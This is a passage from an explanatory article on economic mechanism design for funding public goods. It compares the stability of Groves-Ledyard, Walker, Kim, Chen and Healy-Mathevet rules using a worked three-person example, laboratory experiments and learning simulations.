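for person 1, where γ is the penalty weight. Solving this for any person i gives the best reply

mᵢ = [1.5(Aᵢ − 4) + (γ − 6)μᵢ]/(γ + 3).

So when the others' average rises by one unit, person i's message changes by (γ − 6)/(γ + 3). This fraction lies between −1 and 1 only if γ is above 1.5, and it is zero when γ is 6.

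| Weight γ | Change in reply per unit | Rounds to bring a shared error of 1 below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | never |
| 1.5 | −1 | never |
| 3 | −0.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 60 | 0.86 | 30 |

At a weight of 6, everyone goes straight to 3, 2 and 4, because the best message doesn't depend on what the others send. Larger weights slow convergence again, because people then care more about agreeing with one another than about the quantity, so they all wait for the others to move.

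The necessary weight grows with the size of the group, and for a hundred people with value functions like these it is about 99. Healy and Mathevet cite a 1983 result by Thomas Muench and Mark Walker that in large groups the rule becomes highly unstable unless the designer raises the weight. Raising it makes people's payoffs almost flat around their best message, so they gain little by finding it.

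### Contractive and supermodular mechanisms

A mechanism is contractive if, for any two combinations of messages, the best replies to them are closer together than the original messages by at least some fixed proportion. This has to hold for all the preferences the designer considers possible. In the example, Groves and Ledyard's rule is contractive when γ is above 1.5.

A contractive mechanism has exactly one equilibrium, and Healy and Mathevet prove that people reach it under many kinds of adjustment besides Cournot's. For example, they can respond to an average of recent rounds, as long as they eventually forget the distant past. This matters because, in an experiment Healy published in 2006, replies to the average of the last five rounds fitted people's choices better than replies to the last round alone. If each person's payoff is also concave in their own message, the theorem covers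 people who respond to the whole history of play.

An older approach relies only on the direction of the replies. A game is supermodular if raising one message never makes anyone less inclined to raise theirs, and if the parts of each person's own message reinforce one another in the same way. Groves and Ledyard's rule has this property in the example when γ is at least 6. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that in a supermodular game with a bounded range of messages, adaptive play ends up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. In *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, Chen (2002) made supermodularity a design goal because the theorem covers many of the ways people learn.

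Healy and Mathevet object that the direction of a reply doesn't determine its size. Suppose two people choose numbers between −100 and 100, and each one's best reply is twice the other's number, up to those limits. The game is supermodular and has equilibria where both choose −100, both choose 0 or both choose 100, so the theorem guarantees only that play ends up somewhere in the permitted range. If both start slightly above zero, their numbers rise to 100. If the designer removes the limits, only the equilibrium at zero remains, and play moves away from it.

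Even when play settles, it may settle on a bad equilibrium. Chen describes a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil with a supermodular game that has seven equilibria. Of 14 pairs of players, 12 reached the best equilibrium, but groups of 14 to 16 people tended towards the worst.

### Why one number per person is not enough

James Jordan proved in 1986 that any well-behaved mechanism for reaching competitive market allocations has an unstable equilibrium for some preferences, even when the market allocation is unique. His proof covers a wide range of gradual adjustment processes. Taesung Kim extended the result to public goods and Lindahl allocations in 1987.

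Designers of stable rules therefore assume quasi-linear utility and also need limits on the curvature of value functions. In the example, a price rise of 1 reduces a person's demand by half a unit. If the value were Ax − 0.01x², the same rise would reduce demand by 50 units, so small changes in other people's messages would cause very large responses.

Even under these assumptions, Healy and Mathevet prove that a rule with one number per person cannot both reach the Lindahl allocations and be contractive. The example shows why. Suppose the group gets the total of the messages, each person's price depends only on the others' messages, and the prices always add up to 12. If person 1 asks for one more unit, persons 2 and 3 each cut their request by one unit to restore the total. They also respond to any change in their own prices, but these responses cancel out because person 1's price hasn't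 changed, so any rise in person 2's price is matched by an equal fall in person 3's. Together the two always cut their requests by 2 units for every unit that person 1 adds. The error in the total therefore doubles and changes sign each round, however the designer links prices to messages.

A penalty for choosing a number far from other people's would dampen participants' replies to one another, but the earlier argument about linear taxes shows that a one-number rule that reaches Lindahl allocations cannot include one. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* combines this result with Hurwicz's theorem that efficiency and individual rationality require Lindahl allocations to show that no mechanism with only one number per person can be efficient, individually rational and stable.

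Designers choose which property to give up. Mixing Walker's tax with Groves and Ledyard's keeps stability but loses individual rationality. When the price weight is one fifth of the penalty weight, the paper's condition guarantees stability for the three people if the penalty weight is above 15.

### Adding a second number

With two numbers per person, a designer can put a penalty in the tax that steers people towards equilibrium and disappears once they arrive. In the rule that Healy and Mathevet propose, each person i names a requested quantity rᵢ and a guess sᵢ about the next person's request. The group gets the average of the requests. For one choice of the rule's constants, person 1's tax in the example is

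t₁ = [4 + 2s₃ − ⅔(r₂ + r₃)]x + ½(s₁ − ⅔r₂)² + ½(s₃ − ⅔r₁)²,

and the other two taxes follow the same pattern around the circle. The guess is scaled down, so person 1 does best by naming two-thirds of person 2's request.

If person 2 raises their request by one unit, the average goes up, which makes person 1 want to ask for less, but person 1's price goes down by ⅔, which makes them want to ask for more. With these constants the two effects cancel exactly. A higher s₃ raises person 1's price but also pushes r₁ up through the last penalty, and these effects cancel exactly too. Person 1's best request is therefore (22 − 4)/2 = 9 whatever the others send. The best requests of the other two are 6 and 12.

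The requests are right after one round and the guesses (4, 8 and 6) after two. The average request is 9 units, and the prices equal the Lindahl prices: 4 + 12 − 12 = 4, 4 + 8 − 14 = −2 and 4 + 16 − 10 = 10.

The cancellation is exact only because every value function has the same known curvature. If person 1's value were 40x − 2x², person 1 would cut their request by a quarter of a unit for each unit somebody else added. Messages would still settle, but over more rounds. In general the designer must know bounds on the curvature to choose the constants, and a wider range of possible preferences requires harsher penalties.

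The budget also balances only at equilibrium. If the requests are right but every guess is 1 too low, the three people pay 57 for a good that costs 108. For groups of five or more, Healy and Mathevet correct this by adding to each person's tax a term that depends only on the others' messages. Their rule is then contractive, and the taxes cover the cost exactly for every combination of messages, but the extra terms make it hard to explain to participants.

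Kim's and Chen's rules ask for a request and a prediction of the total quantity. Van Essen and colleagues show that in the three-person example Kim's rule is stable under best replies, with errors in the total shrinking by about 18 per cent a round on average. Chen's rule adds two weights to Kim's. With the values that Van Essen and colleagues used in their experiment, person 1's tax is

t₁ = [4 − 21(r₂ + r₃) + 7(p₂ + p₃)]x + ½(p₁ − x)² + 4(p₂ − x)² + 4(p₃ − x)².

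The last two terms charge person 1 when the others predict wrongly, which gives person 1 a reason to bring the total towards their predictions. If the weights on these terms are γ and δ, the game is supermodular for these three people when γ is between 2δ + 3 and 3δ. The experiment used γ = 21 and δ = 8, and Kim's rule corresponds to γ = 1 and δ = 0.

Large weights make mistakes expensive. Suppose everyone predicts 9 units, but person 2 asks for one too many and the group gets 10. Taxes then fall short of the cost by 18.5 under Kim's rule and by 394.5 under Chen's. Chen's shortfall is more than the largest net benefit the group could get from the good.

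### Messages that reach only neighbours

All these rules assume that everyone's messages reach everyone whose tax depends on them. In *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees*, Sinha and Anastasopoulos let each person hear only their immediate neighbours in a network. Each person names a request and keeps a list of copies of everybody's requests, including their own.

Suppose persons 1 and 3 can each hear only person 2. Person 2 copies person 1's request, and person 3 reads it from person 2's list, so a change in a request takes longer to reach people who are further away. Small penalties discourage inaccurate copying. Each copy is slightly smaller than its original, which makes the replies contractive, and the rule scales the copies back up before it calculates the quantity and the prices.

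Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove that the mechanism has a single equilibrium, that it is optimal, and that all the adjustment processes in Healy and Mathevet's theorem lead to it. They again assume known limits on curvature, and the budget balances only at equilibrium. The messages are also long. With 31 people, each sends 32 numbers, for a total of 992, while Walker's rule would need a total of 31.

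The simulations used groups of that size on a branching tree and on a random network with many more links. In one version people responded to the average of the last ten rounds, and in the other they gave recent rounds more weight. The distance to equilibrium shrank exponentially in every case, and it shrank faster on the better-connected network and when people gave recent rounds more weight. The proof alone guarantees only much slower convergence, because the copies on the tree were only about 0.025 per cent smaller than their originals, and the guaranteed improvement per round cannot exceed that.

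### Testing the penalty weight on people

Laboratory experiments came before much of this theory and prompted some of it. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, varied the penalty weight and found that, in the models of behaviour they fitted, it alone explained nearly 70 per cent of the data. Play settled faster and more steadily when the weight was high.

Healy and Mathevet compare later results with the theory, using the value functions from experiments by Chen and Tang in 1998 and by Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard in 2011. Groups had five members, and some of the value functions curved eight times as sharply as those in the three-person example. With these value functions, the rule is contractive from a weight of 30 and supermodular from 80. Play did not converge at a weight of 1, converged very slowly at 10, and converged rapidly from 30 upwards. At 260 it began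 to slow down again, consistent with the table of weights above.

These results count against making supermodularity a requirement. Chen reported in 2002 that play had converged in every public goods experiment that used a supermodular game and in none of the others. But play converged rapidly at 30, which is well below the supermodular range. The slow convergence at 10 is harder to explain, because play should diverge there if people best reply to the last round. Healy and Mathevet suggest that people may adjust in a way that can be stable even without contraction.

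Mechanisms that rely on longer chains of reasoning have done worse. In 1992, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima designed a mechanism that people can solve by repeatedly ruling out bad messages. When Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested a mechanism of this kind in 1996, their subjects didn't move towards the equilibrium over 14 rounds.

A dominant strategy doesn't guarantee that participants reach the intended equilibrium if other messages are just as good for them. People sometimes settled on unwanted equilibria in tests of VCG mechanisms by Timothy Cason and colleagues in 2003, and in Healy's 2006 experiment.

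### Three Lindahl rules in the laboratory

Play under Walker's rule did not converge in Chen and Tang's experiment or in Healy's. Van Essen and colleagues then compared Walker's rule directly with Kim's and Chen's, using the values in the three-person example. Nine groups of three students at the University of Arizona used each rule for 40 rounds, and the groups stayed together throughout. Students knew only their own A, and after each round they saw everyone's messages, the quantity and their own profit.

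An on-screen calculator let participants try their own messages against any the others might send, and most used it almost every round. The experimenters paid them for one round drawn at random, at six cents per point, so the Lindahl payoff of 81 was worth $4.86.

The table shows averages for rounds 31 to 40.

| | Chen | Kim | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of requests from equilibrium | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
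| Distance of quantity from 9 units | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Distance of taxes from Lindahl taxes | 378 | 30 | 86 |
| Surplus from the good (243 possible) | 189 | 186 | 100 |
| Students worse off than with no good | 43% | 6% | 28% |
| Budget imbalance | 947 | 43 | 0 |

Walker's rule performed as the theory predicts. Its average surplus fell from 137 in the first ten rounds to 56 and then 25, before recovering to 100. Requests were limited to between −5 and 15 units, which stopped the swings from growing indefinitely.

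Students using Chen's rule came closest to their equilibrium requests, and did so soonest, but the weights that moved them towards equilibrium also magnified their remaining errors. Over the last 30 rounds, 70 per cent of the imbalances under Chen's rule were larger than 243, the most that the good could be worth to the group. Under Kim's rule, 90 per cent were below 100.

Van Essen and colleagues also tested smaller weights, 9 and 3, the lowest that keep the game supermodular. Imbalances were still above 243 in 68 per cent of cases, requests ended up further from equilibrium, and the surplus in the last ten rounds was 132 instead of 189. They conclude that Kim's rule is the best of the three, although it isn't supermodular. Healy and Mathevet report that in a later experiment Van Essen's own two-number rule also did better than Chen's, again because its penalties and imbalances were smaller.

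No group can be said to have reached the equilibrium. Requests under Kim's and Chen's rules stopped getting closer in the last ten rounds, and no rule produced the Lindahl taxes. If the budget imbalance counts as a cost, Kim's rule was worth about 186 − 43 = 143 to the group at the end. In theory, the collection box would give 240 with these values. That is not a laboratory result, but it suggests that a group with one very keen member could lose more from a complicated rule than from free riding. If all three people had A = 22, the collection box would give 195, and a rule would have more room to help.

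### Simulated learners

A learning rule called regret matching leads to correlated equilibria, in which shared signals may link people's messages. Each player considers the past rounds in which they sent the same message as last time and calculates how much more they would have gained in those rounds by sending each alternative. The larger this gain, or regret, the more likely they are to switch to that alternative. Otherwise they repeat their last message. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that when everyone does this, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Players need to know the rules, the past messages and their own preferences, but not anyone else's preferences.

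*Correlated equilibrium implementation* includes a simulation of a buyer and a seller who use a simpler version, in which they calculate how much better off they would have been sending one particular message in every round. In general, this version is only sure to lead to a larger set of outcomes that includes the correlated equilibria. The item is worth 12 or 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 2 or 8. The designer wants them to trade at 6 if both the value and the cost are low, and at 10 otherwise. In the simulation, the item is worth 12 and costs 8, so the price should be 10 and each should gain 2.

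The players started by choosing messages at random and settled on truthful reports after about 200 rounds. Under the mechanism by Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, in which a planner draws an announcer and a checker, they typically took 2,500 rounds or more to learn and paid far more in fines while learning. A variant of that mechanism took about 5,000 rounds.

The comparison has one buyer and one seller with two possible types each, and no human subjects. Even the fastest of the three took five times as many rounds as the students in Arizona played. Users whose devices exchange messages many times a second could get through that many rounds, but three neighbours deciding about a lamp could not.

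### What naive players do not reveal

In several of these experiments, people who knew nothing about the others' preferences still moved towards an equilibrium that only someone with full information could calculate. Such convergence among people who simply respond to what they see supports the mass-action interpretation of Nash equilibrium.

The convergence theorem is much less informative about a participant who has worked out how the others respond. A stable rule can even make manipulation easier for such a person, because the others settle quickly and predictably around whatever message that person keeps sending. Under Healy and Mathevet's rule with the constants above, suppose person 1 always requests −1.8 units instead of 9. Persons 2 and 3 still converge as the theorem guarantees, requesting 6 and 12, and person 3 soon learns to guess correctly. The group ends up with 5.4 units and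 person 1 gets a payoff of about 146, just as when person 1 keeps pretending that A is 0.4.

Groves and Ledyard's rule is harder to exploit in this way, but how much harder depends on the weight. At a weight of 6, one person's message doesn't affect the others' best messages, so nobody can lead the others. At 60, the others follow the average closely. Person 3 could then always send 4 instead of the equilibrium message of 3.1, which would bring the group up to 11.25 units. Person 3's payoff would rise from about 135 to about 141, while the total surplus would fall from 243 to about 228.

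The Arizona experiment can't show whether any students tried deliberate understatement, because slow learning would also leave requests away from equilibrium, and Van Essen and colleagues measured only how far away they were. The students had 40 rounds with the same two partners, which is long enough to profit from understatement, but they played for a few dollars and didn't know the others' values. A company whose software plays the same game every day would have more data and more reason to look for such an advantage.
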